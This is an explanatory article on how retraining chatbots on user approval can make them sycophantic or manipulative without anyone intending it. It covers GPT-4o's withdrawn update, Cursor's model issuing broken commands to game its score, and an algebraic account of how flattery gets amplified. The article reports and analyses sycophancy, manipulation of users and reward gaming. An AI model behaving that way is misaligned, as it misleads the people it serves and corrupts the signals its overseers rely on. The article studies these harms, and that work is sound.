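# Can selection on user approval make chatbots manipulative without intent?

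## How deployed chatbots are retrained and chosen on user approval

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that writes replies to whatever a person types. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. Companies retrain these models every few months or faster, partly based on how people reacted to earlier versions, including which replies got a thumbs-up, which version users preferred, and how many came back the next day. An approval signal is any measure of user liking that a company uses to train or choose a model. Selection is the process by which some replies, model versions or products become more common because they score better on a measure. Selection can produce results that nobody planned, which raises the question of whether approval signals could make a chatbot manipulate its users without the company or the model intending it.

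### Training a chatbot

Training starts with pre-training. Engineers give the network text from books, websites and computer code, have it predict each next word, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. The trained network can continue almost any text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant and may well follow a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a public account of how the company updates ChatGPT, describes this stage as training on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

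In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores used in training are based on human judgments. People cannot read millions of replies, so raters compare a limited number, typically in pairs, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual method. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring reply. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of zero means even odds and a gap of one means about 73 percent. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy, which is the model's distribution of replies before that round of training. A cruder method, best-of-N, draws N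 candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither method uses information about why people liked a reply.

### Paid raters and users

For most of RLHF's history, the raters were paid. Paid raters work from written guidelines, so a company can tell them to check facts or mark down flattery, and the conversations they rate are usually not about their own lives. Users usually don't leave ratings, and when they do, they are rating their own conversations for their own reasons.

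*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues for training on feedback from users because expert annotators may not share users' priorities. It acknowledges that user feedback is messier, since it is sparse, often just a yes or no, and occasionally adversarial. The paper lists many forms this feedback can take, including clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, continuing or dropping the conversation, writing a pleased or irritated follow-up, and coming back the next day. For their own training, Han, Chen and colleagues chose the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply.

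One reason for that choice was that users' reactions correlated with whether they kept using the chatbot. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in the second week, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. A share of thumbs-up higher by the same amount was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to react positively and to stay. Still, it helps explain why a company would treat reactions as an early sign of whether users will stay.

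Going back to paid raters would not remove the problem, because they can also favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues show how such a bias passes from the raters' comparisons into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

### Where approval decides what survives

Selection on approval happens at several points, and they run at very different speeds.

The smallest unit of selection is a single reply. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the answers that score well. User approval is only one part of the score. OpenAI also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and its staff decide how much each counts. For the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew that update within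 days because it was too sycophantic. At Meta, one round of such training took a day or two on 256 specialised chips. The fastest cycle is at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe collecting users' reactions to a coding model, retraining it, testing it and releasing the result as often as every five hours.

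Selection also happens between whole model versions. OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a candidate. The candidate goes through fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, then safety evaluations and a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, a small group of users gets the candidate while others keep the existing model. Staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns between the groups, then release the version they approve to everyone. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o this way in its first year, or about one every two to three months.

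*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions of one 2025 update and sent users only the handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. By then, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. User approval therefore decided among candidates that had already passed the other tests, and it had the most influence over behaviour those tests did not cover. Sycophancy was one such behaviour, because OpenAI had no launch test for it in early 2025. Han and colleagues suggest using approval even earlier, by running each candidate through the reward model before release and holding back any that would lower the predicted rate of hearts. They add that this score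 should not be the only check.

Selection also happens between products, because customers choose between chatbots and a company that loses customers has less money for its next model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated goals that included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Such a target can influence decisions about which versions to release and how to train them. Selection between products takes months or years, and companies can overrule it. Fortune (2026) reported that devoted users had once saved GPT-4o from retirement, but OpenAI then set a final date of 13 February 2026, when about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day.

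In the last case, selection happens without a company's involvement. People share chatbot text with one another, such as clever prompts, striking transcripts, and instructions that make the chatbot take on a certain persona. These texts vary, and whether one spreads depends only on whether readers find it worth pasting into their own chats or reposting. Some copies may end up in the training data of later models. A cycle can take minutes, and nobody schedules it or checks the text for safety between copies.

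### Sycophancy

The behaviour most often blamed on approval is sycophancy: agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than accuracy or the user's interest warrants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly this sense in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. The narrower definition is easier to measure because the belief can be checked against the facts, but it misses many cases. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which validates the user while contradicting what they said.

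Researchers have not settled on one meaning of sycophancy, which Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a fragmented construct in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a user's false claim and praising the user as distinct behaviours, so a measurement of one can't stand in for the other. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that the word traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent with reasons. An early description by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), also implies a motive, since it refers to people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". The definition above describes only a pattern in the replies and does not assume a motive.

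Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

### Why approval and benefit part

Users often approve of responses that benefit them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a programmer whose code won't run finds out quickly. But users can also approve of responses that don't benefit them, for several reasons. Selecting chatbots on approval is a concern mainly because of these cases.

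Users can rate a reply before its consequences appear. A user who is told that a resignation letter is perfect can click thumbs-up before the employer has read it. Even Cursor's model gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, while a bug may surface much later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ratings of a chatbot may also miss harms that occur outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a harm that builds over time in people's dealings with each other.

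People also like validation. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read replies to an invented dilemma, while others discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat. Compared with people who got a disapproving reply, those who got a sycophantic one were 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to return. This last result suggests that tracking return visits may not correct the short-sightedness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it measures stated intentions and not actual visits.

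Those experiments lacked a neutral chatbot for comparison. A study by Braden Hall and William Hart, described in Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, partly fills that gap. In the study, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed answers. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the affirming one.

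Finally, users can only judge what they notice. Participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was repeating their own view. Someone who takes flattery for a neutral verdict has no reason to rate it lower. Automatic scoring has blind spots too. Cursor's engineers at first threw out training examples in which the model had issued a broken command. Broken commands therefore never lowered the score, and the model came to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues found and fixed the fault, and they argue that real users trying to get something done are harder to fool than a benchmark. That is plausible for code, because users can see whether it works, but a person asking who was right in a quarrel has no similar test.

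### Planned, selected or a side effect

If a chatbot flatters people in ways that keep them coming back and leave some of them worse off, one explanation is that somebody planned it. The company may have accepted the flattery because it wanted the extra use, or the model itself may be pursuing a strategy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to bring people back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But a company can foresee harm without intending it, and one employee's warning does not show that the company planned it.

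Alternatively, the behaviour may have been selected. Flattering replies and chatbot versions would then have become more common because they scored better on approval, whether or not anyone foresaw this. In that case, winning approval would be a selected effect of flattery, meaning an effect that explains why flattery spread.

The remaining possibility is that the manipulation is a by-product of something else. A model might flatter because its pre-training text is full of polite people, or because its makers wanted it to be supportive and made it more so than they intended. OpenAI leaned towards this explanation when it wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Biologists face a similar question when an infected animal behaves in a way that helps its parasite spread. The behavior may have evolved because it helps the parasite, or it may be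 an accident of being ill. For chatbots, the answer affects the remedy. Changing the approval signal should reduce flattery that approval selected, but flattery that came from the pre-training text could persist even if a company stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings altogether.

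## What manipulation without intent would be

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention, and their accounts lead to different conclusions even in a simple case. Familiar cases involve someone who intends to manipulate, such as a car dealer who plays on a buyer's pride, or Iago, who tricks Othello into suspecting his wife. If manipulation does require an intention, selection alone can't make a chatbot manipulative, and a chatbot that selection has made flattering is merely giving bad advice.

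Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a plan to put their savings into a café that couldn't plausibly earn enough to cover its rent. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and the user signs the lease. The chatbot praised the plan because earlier users gave more thumbs-up to praise than to criticism, and training then made praise more likely. No engineer asked for flattery, and nothing in the model predicts how the praise will affect the user.

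### Accounts that require an intention

Many definitions of manipulation include an intention to steer someone by illegitimate means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects several. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting. Gregory Whitfield requires an intentional attempt to change what someone wants or does, by methods that let the manipulator deny having tried. Robert Noggle's older account defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them, for instance by inducing a false belief or undeserved guilt. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make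 them, and it also requires an intention.

On all these accounts, the café chatbot doesn't manipulate its user. Neither do its engineers, who wanted replies that people would like and weren't trying to mislead anyone.

Accounts of manipulation have good reason to include intention, because the words of a message rarely show whether it is manipulative. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Likewise, "this is a bold plan" can be manipulative or an honest opinion. To tell which, one has to know how the words came about. Intention is one way to distinguish the cases, and an account that drops it has to replace it with another.

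AI companies also use definitions that refer to intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as deliberately getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The researchers ran experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, counting manipulative cues in the model's replies and measuring whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Neither measurement shows whether the model did anything deliberately. The aim came from the researchers, who gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use particular manipulative cues. Nobody gave the café chatbot a hidden goal, so counting its flattery in the same way would not settle whether the definition covers it.

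### Accounts that weaken or drop the intention

Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. The manipulator needn't be aware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Manne argues that Joan is still manipulating them, and that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. A defender of the stricter view can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But that view also has trouble accounting for young children, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since they can seem manipulative before they are able to form complicated intentions.

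Manne's argument supports the café case less strongly than it may seem to. Joan gives the presents because of a motive she doesn't recognise, but the chatbot, as described, has no motive. The argument applies better to the people who build it. A product team may believe that it is improving the user's experience while a wish to stop users leaving guides its choices. Baron's account also fits the team if its members aimed for approval and didn't much care how the model got it.

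Michael Klenk's account comes closer to covering the chatbot itself. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk first defined manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons for it. Manipulators needn't be trying to mislead, and would use good reasons if those worked best. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) explains, many manipulators plan with great care but aren't concerned with showing people reasons.

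The first version requires someone with an aim. The later one allows a function to take the place of that aim, so an influence can be non-accidental even if nobody intended it. Klenk's example is a subscription that is hard to cancel. It is designed that way because the difficulty locks customers in, whatever any particular designer had in mind. Some A/B testing tools automatically install the winning design, so an owner who only wanted more sales can end up with such a page. The café case fits the later version because the praise is there to win approval, not to show the user reasons.

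This account may class too many replies as manipulative. If users reward correct answers, approval explains those answers too. Klenk accepts that a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is still acting manipulatively. By that standard, a chatbot trained only on approval would be manipulative even when it told the truth. Klenk also describes a manipulator as someone who would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons, which gives a more sensible result. Users would have rewarded the praise whether or not it told them anything about the café, but they wouldn't have rewarded code that didn't run. Companies also reward correctness directly, so approval alone rarely explains a real chatbot's replies. Klenk concedes that it is still hard to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

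Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson avoid much of this problem by adding a condition on the influence. They developed the view in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative Machines*, and a shorter version appears in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer who builds an Instagram algorithm to show people videos they will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and ends up showing extreme right-wing propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer does not foresee this.

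Pepp and her co-authors argue that the algorithm manipulates its viewers because it meets two conditions. Its behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency partly explains why it behaves that way. The second condition rules out accidental influence. In another of their examples, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like an ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel without engaging his judgement, but that effect doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

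On this account, the café chatbot is manipulative if praise tends to win people over without giving them grounds, and if that tendency helps explain why the model praises. Correct code doesn't meet the first condition, however much users like it. The second condition depends on the chatbot's history, so two chatbots could send identical praise and only one be manipulative, because the other picked up the habit from polite text in pre-training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this account among the views on which machines manipulate only in a looser sense. But the account's proponents mean it literally, and write in the Cardiff University piece that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

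Manipulation can also be defined by what happens to the person affected. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello's jealousy would still be a product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot. Whether the café's owner was manipulated then depends on whether the praise wronged them, and that depends on what a chatbot's users are entitled to. Someone who asked for an honest assessment has a stronger complaint than someone who asked for encouragement.

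### Deception without a mind

Biologists routinely describe deception in animals without assuming that the animals intend to deceive. Females of some *Photuris* firefly species answer the flashes of males from another genus, *Photinus*, by imitating a *Photinus* female's reply, and eat the males that come. Ancestors that gave the false reply ate better and left more offspring, so luring males is what the flash was selected for.

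The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a general definition of deception in his book *Signals* (2010). A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state of the world that doesn't hold, or lowers the probability of the one that does. It is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The predatory firefly's flash qualifies because it makes a mate seem more likely when only a predator is there. The definition doesn't require the sender to have a mind, so it can apply to bacteria as well as to people.

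One objection is that this definition counts too much as deception. Suppose monkeys have a single alarm call for leopards and eagles, and that a leopard, an eagle and no predator are equally likely. The call raises the probability of a leopard from one third to one half. If the predator is an eagle, the call has raised the probability of something false, so it carries misinformation, even though the monkeys have no call that is more accurate. If callers also benefit from a response that harms the hearers, perhaps because the hearers climb a tree and the eagle takes one of them, the call counts as deceptive. Many vague signals between animals with different interests could also count as deceptive.

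To fix this, Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte proposed in *Deception: a functional account* (2018) that a signal is deceptive only if its function is to misinform. If a signal's function is the effect it was selected for, the alarm call no longer counts as deceptive, because it spread by helping hearers escape real predators. The firefly's flash still counts because it spread by misleading males.

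This remedy depends on separating the effect that selection favoured from others that merely came with it. A heart pumps blood and thumps, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, the green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy has selected them for their size. A chatbot's confident tone could be like the colour. Users may have rewarded clear answers that also happened to sound confident, and the confidence may have misled some of them. Misleading people would then be a harmful effect of the tone, but not the effect that selection favoured.

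### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers need measurable terms to test for manipulation in AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible definitions along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what, and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user. In the café case, one path runs from the praise to the user's good mood to the thumbs-up. Influencing the user's mood would therefore increase the reward, but training may never have found this strategy. A model can also produce manipulative replies without the incentive, by imitating the manipulation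 in novels and on websites. Carroll and colleagues think approval training probably creates incentives of this kind. One possible example is authoritative wording, which may lead raters to approve of wrong answers. The misleading effect would itself have earned the reward, unlike the colour of the balls.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about the system's consciousness or moral status. They want to separate systems that manipulate as part of a deliberate pattern from those that do so by chance. Under one proposal they discuss, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world. This is hard to check because researchers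 usually can't read a language model's goals or world model directly.

Another proposed test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In the café case, the answer depends on what counts as the system. If users began to punish praise, the next round of training would reduce it, but the model already in use might go on praising everyone. Most of the adaptation would then come from the training process, which does not plan, so adaptation is weak evidence of a plan.

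Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers can't apply a definition that includes intent until they agree on how to measure intent. A definition without it may cover accidents, such as a harmful and covert reply that a model happens to try once during training. But a definition can exclude accidents without mentioning intent. It can require the behaviour to be systematic, which rules out a one-off reply, and it can adopt the condition that Pepp and her co-authors place on a behaviour's history, which rules out patterns that arose for unrelated reasons.

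Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. Klenk disagrees, using the example of Zaire, a marketing expert with no plans to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why, but still begins to doubt her decision. Flattery may work the same way, since a user can know that chatbots flatter people and still come away more confident about the café. A definition of manipulation that required complete ignorance would exclude this user.

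One definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. This requires a comparison. For the café's owner, the alternative might be an honest chatbot, no chatbot, or a friend who also liked the idea, and the answer could differ for each. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it undermines someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person goes on to believe or do. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how likely the manipulation was to succeed. Counting flattering replies therefore doesn't measure how much flattery harms users.

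### Who might have the intention

People who ask whether a chatbot's manipulation is intentional may be asking about the model or about the company that developed it. The model would have an intention, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if it worked out that praise would win the user over and gave praise for that reason. Experiments can test whether trained models do this. The people at the company certainly have intentions, though they may not all have the same ones.

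The selection process is a third candidate for having intentions, but it has none. It counts thumbs-up, updates weights and compares versions, and none of these steps involves a view of what should happen to the user. Saying "the algorithm wants you to stay" describes a result as if it were a motive. One candidate can also have an intention that another lacks. The imaginary Instagram engineer built a manipulative system without meaning to, and a company could set out to hook its users with a model that plans nothing.

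Developers can also be involved to different degrees. A company aims at manipulation if it chooses flattery to keep users. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, described something close to this when he said its makers knew the product would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology" (quoted in Klenk). A company foresees manipulation if it expects a version to flatter people but releases it for another reason, such as better coding. It neglects the risk of manipulation if it never checks for it.

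If an update happens to remove a chatbot's flattery, the staff's reaction helps show whether they were aiming for flattery or only foresaw it. They would try to restore it if they were relying on it to keep users, but would be glad it was gone if they had only tolerated it. A company can move from neglect to foresight without any change in its chatbot, for example by reading complaints about flattery and doing nothing.

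Neglect doesn't excuse companies. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably, and the Cardiff University piece ends with a call for companies to take precautions before release. But how much a company is to blame is a separate question from how the flattery became common.

### The European Union's ban

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems doesn't depend entirely on the developer's intent. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

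A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, add that the provider needn't have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban also doesn't depend on the provider's intention.

The word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with this. A strict reading would exempt a technique that nobody chose, such as praise that became common through thumbs-up ratings. If the word instead refers to a technique's function, it fits better with "or the effect", and the ban comes close to Klenk's later account. Either way, the requirement of significant harm, which Akbulut and colleagues also point out, excludes a lot of everyday flattery. Losing one's savings on a café might count as significant harm, but a student getting too much praise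 for an essay probably wouldn't.

### A working definition

From here on, manipulation without intent means systematic influence that bypasses or exploits the user's judgement, leaves the user worse off in some way, and became common because it won approval.

"Systematic" excludes the odd reply that goes wrong by chance. The condition about judgement excludes working code and good advice, which users may like as much as flattery. That condition can be met even when the influence isn't hidden, so it can cover people who know they are being flattered. The influence must also leave someone worse off in some way beyond the loss of a well-reasoned choice, for example through lost money, a damaged friendship or a worse decision. Otherwise every influence that bypassed judgement would meet this condition too. A kind word that leaves nobody worse off isn't manipulation in this sense.

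The last condition, that the influence itself earned users' approval in the past, is the hardest to check. If users rewarded a clearer style and flattery merely came with it, the flattery is a by-product, however much harm it does. The definition still applies if a company notices what approval has favoured and decides to keep it. Anyone who believes that manipulation requires intent can use the philosopher Sven Nyholm's term, "manipulation-like" influence, but would need the same evidence to establish it.

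## How selection on approval changes behaviour without foresight

Flattery can become more common in a chatbot's replies even if nobody intends it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the size of this increase for an idealised version of RLHF. Their short algebraic proof applies to any measurable behaviour in a reply.

### From scores to new probabilities

For a single prompt, such as the question about the café, the base policy gives every possible reply a probability, and the reward model gives every reply a score, r. Training adjusts the probabilities to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

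This problem has exactly one best solution. Each reply's new probability is its old probability times e^(βr), where e is about 2.72, divided by a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. If one reply scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 4.

Call exp(βr) the reply's weight, w, and let g stand for the behaviour of interest. For flattery, g is 1 if the reply flatters and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g equals the base policy's average of g × w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the old average of g gives the change:

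change in g = [mean(g × w) − mean(g) × mean(w)] / mean(w)

The part in square brackets is the definition of a covariance. It is positive if replies that show the behaviour tend to have higher weights than replies that don't, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. So

change in g = Cov(g, w) / mean(w)

Both quantities on the right describe the base policy before the round of training begins. Anyone with a large sample of its replies and their scores could therefore estimate how training would change flattery, sentence length, or a habit the company had never thought about. If β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance of g with the score itself, and its direction depends only on whether flattering replies score higher on average than the others.

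### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists use almost the same formula. The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + mean(w × change in trait)

Here w is relative fitness, the number of copies a type leaves divided by the average, so its mean is one. The covariance is the part of the change that comes from some types leaving more copies than others. The other term, which biologists often call the transmission term, covers changes between parent and offspring, for example through mutation.

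The formula for chatbots is the Price equation without the transmission term, which covers changes between parent and offspring. Idealised training doesn't need that term because it changes how often a reply appears but not its text. In real training, however, all of a model's replies come from the same network, so an update that makes one piece of praise more likely can also change answers to prompts that nobody rated. A complete formula would need an extra term for this spillover.

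The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Frank calls the Price equation a notational description of change, and it holds for any process that makes some things more common, even one in which a person picks the winners by hand. The substance of the claim about chatbots comes from two further facts that need checking: that training shifts probabilities roughly in line with exp(βr), and that the covariance for flattery is positive.

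For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of flattering replies under the base policy, m₁ their average weight, and m₀ the average weight of all the other replies. Then

change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / mean(w)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. It is largest when half the replies flatter and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, has a p close to zero on that prompt, so training has almost no flattery to amplify.

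### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of the base policy's replies to the café question flatter the user, and that flattering replies all score 0.5 higher than the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would then prefer the flattering reply in about 62 percent of comparisons, a fairly mild preference.

With β = 1, selection multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5), or 1.65, from 1:9 to 1.65:9. Flattery's share of replies rises from 10 percent to about 15 percent. With β = 4, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4, and the share reaches 45 percent.

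A company can also reach the same result in small steps. If it trains with β = 1, takes the result as the new base policy and trains again on the same scores, the weights multiply, so two rounds have the same effect as one round with β = 2. Over four rounds, flattery rises from 10 percent to 15, 23, 33 and then 45 percent. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would not find any single round alarming.

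Best-of-N follows the same logic with a different weight. Let U be the fraction of the base policy's replies that a given reply matches or beats on score. The chance that it beats N − 1 random rivals is U multiplied by itself N − 1 times. The average of this weight is 1/N, because exactly one candidate in N wins, and dividing by 1/N is the same as multiplying by N:

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

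Best-of-N depends only on how the replies rank. If 10 percent of replies are flattering and these always outrank the rest, best-of-N returns a flattering reply unless all N candidates lack flattery, which has probability 0.9^N. Best-of-4 therefore gives 34 percent flattery and best-of-16 gives 81 percent, even if flattering replies always lead by only a hundredth of a point. With the exponential weights, the same lead would raise flattery only from 10 to 10.4 percent, even at β = 4. In practice the scores of flattering and honest replies overlap, so best-of-N would amplify flattery less than calculated here.

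### What the calculation requires

Selection on approval requires variation in behaviour. If a base policy never flatters, selection will not make it start, however much users would like flattery, because a weight can only multiply a probability that is already there. Flattery easily meets this requirement because chatbots' pre-training text contains many examples of it.

The only other requirements are that there is a gap in reward and that the model keeps its new probabilities until the next round. The derivation does not assume that the model has a goal, represents the user's feelings, or predicts what the user will do next. Training acts on approval the user has already given. Selection by birds can similarly make moths the colour of bark without the moths knowing anything about birds.

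The derivation shows that planning is unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out a goal. A model that had worked out how to please its raters would change according to the same formula, because the formula takes the replies as given, however the model produced them. Whether real models plan is an empirical question.

### When users differ

The formula applies to each prompt separately, which matters if users react differently to flattery. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable and reward flattery, with a gap of +1, while the other 98 percent punish it, with a gap of −1. (An experiment on training with simulated users tested the same proportion.) Suppose also that the two groups can be distinguished by something in their prompts, and that β is 2.

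For the gameable users, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 7.4, which raises its share from 10 to 45 percent. For everyone else, the odds fall by the same factor, and the share drops to 1.5 percent. The average across all users falls from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent. A company that tracked only this average would conclude that training had fixed most of the problem, even though the gameable users, who make up 2 percent of all users, were receiving well over a third of the remaining flattery.

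A chatbot can tell users apart by a crude cue, without a model of the user. If gameable users mention being lonely more often, for example, flattery will score higher on prompts that mention loneliness, and training will make it more common on those prompts. Without any such cue, the model has to treat all users alike. The average gap would then be −0.96, and flattery would fall to 1.6 percent for the gameable users too. A model that is better at detecting differences between people can therefore do more harm under the same approval signal.

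### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues show that the gap can come only from raters' comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average gap equals the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply.

Suppose nine in ten flattering replies are subtle, and raters prefer them to an honest reply 60 percent of the time. The tenth is blatant, and raters prefer it only 1 percent of the time. Flattery then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds score is slightly lower than that of honest replies because the blatant replies lose so heavily. Very gentle training (β below about 0.1) would reduce flattery a little. With β = 1, however, the blatant replies all but disappear, the subtle ones become more common, and flattery rises from 10 to 13 percent of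 all replies. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the direction of the change can reverse as training gets stronger.

Subtle flattery of this kind is common. Stanford's news report (2026) on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues notes that the models rarely told users outright that they were "right". Asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In their earlier preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective about as often as they did the critical one.

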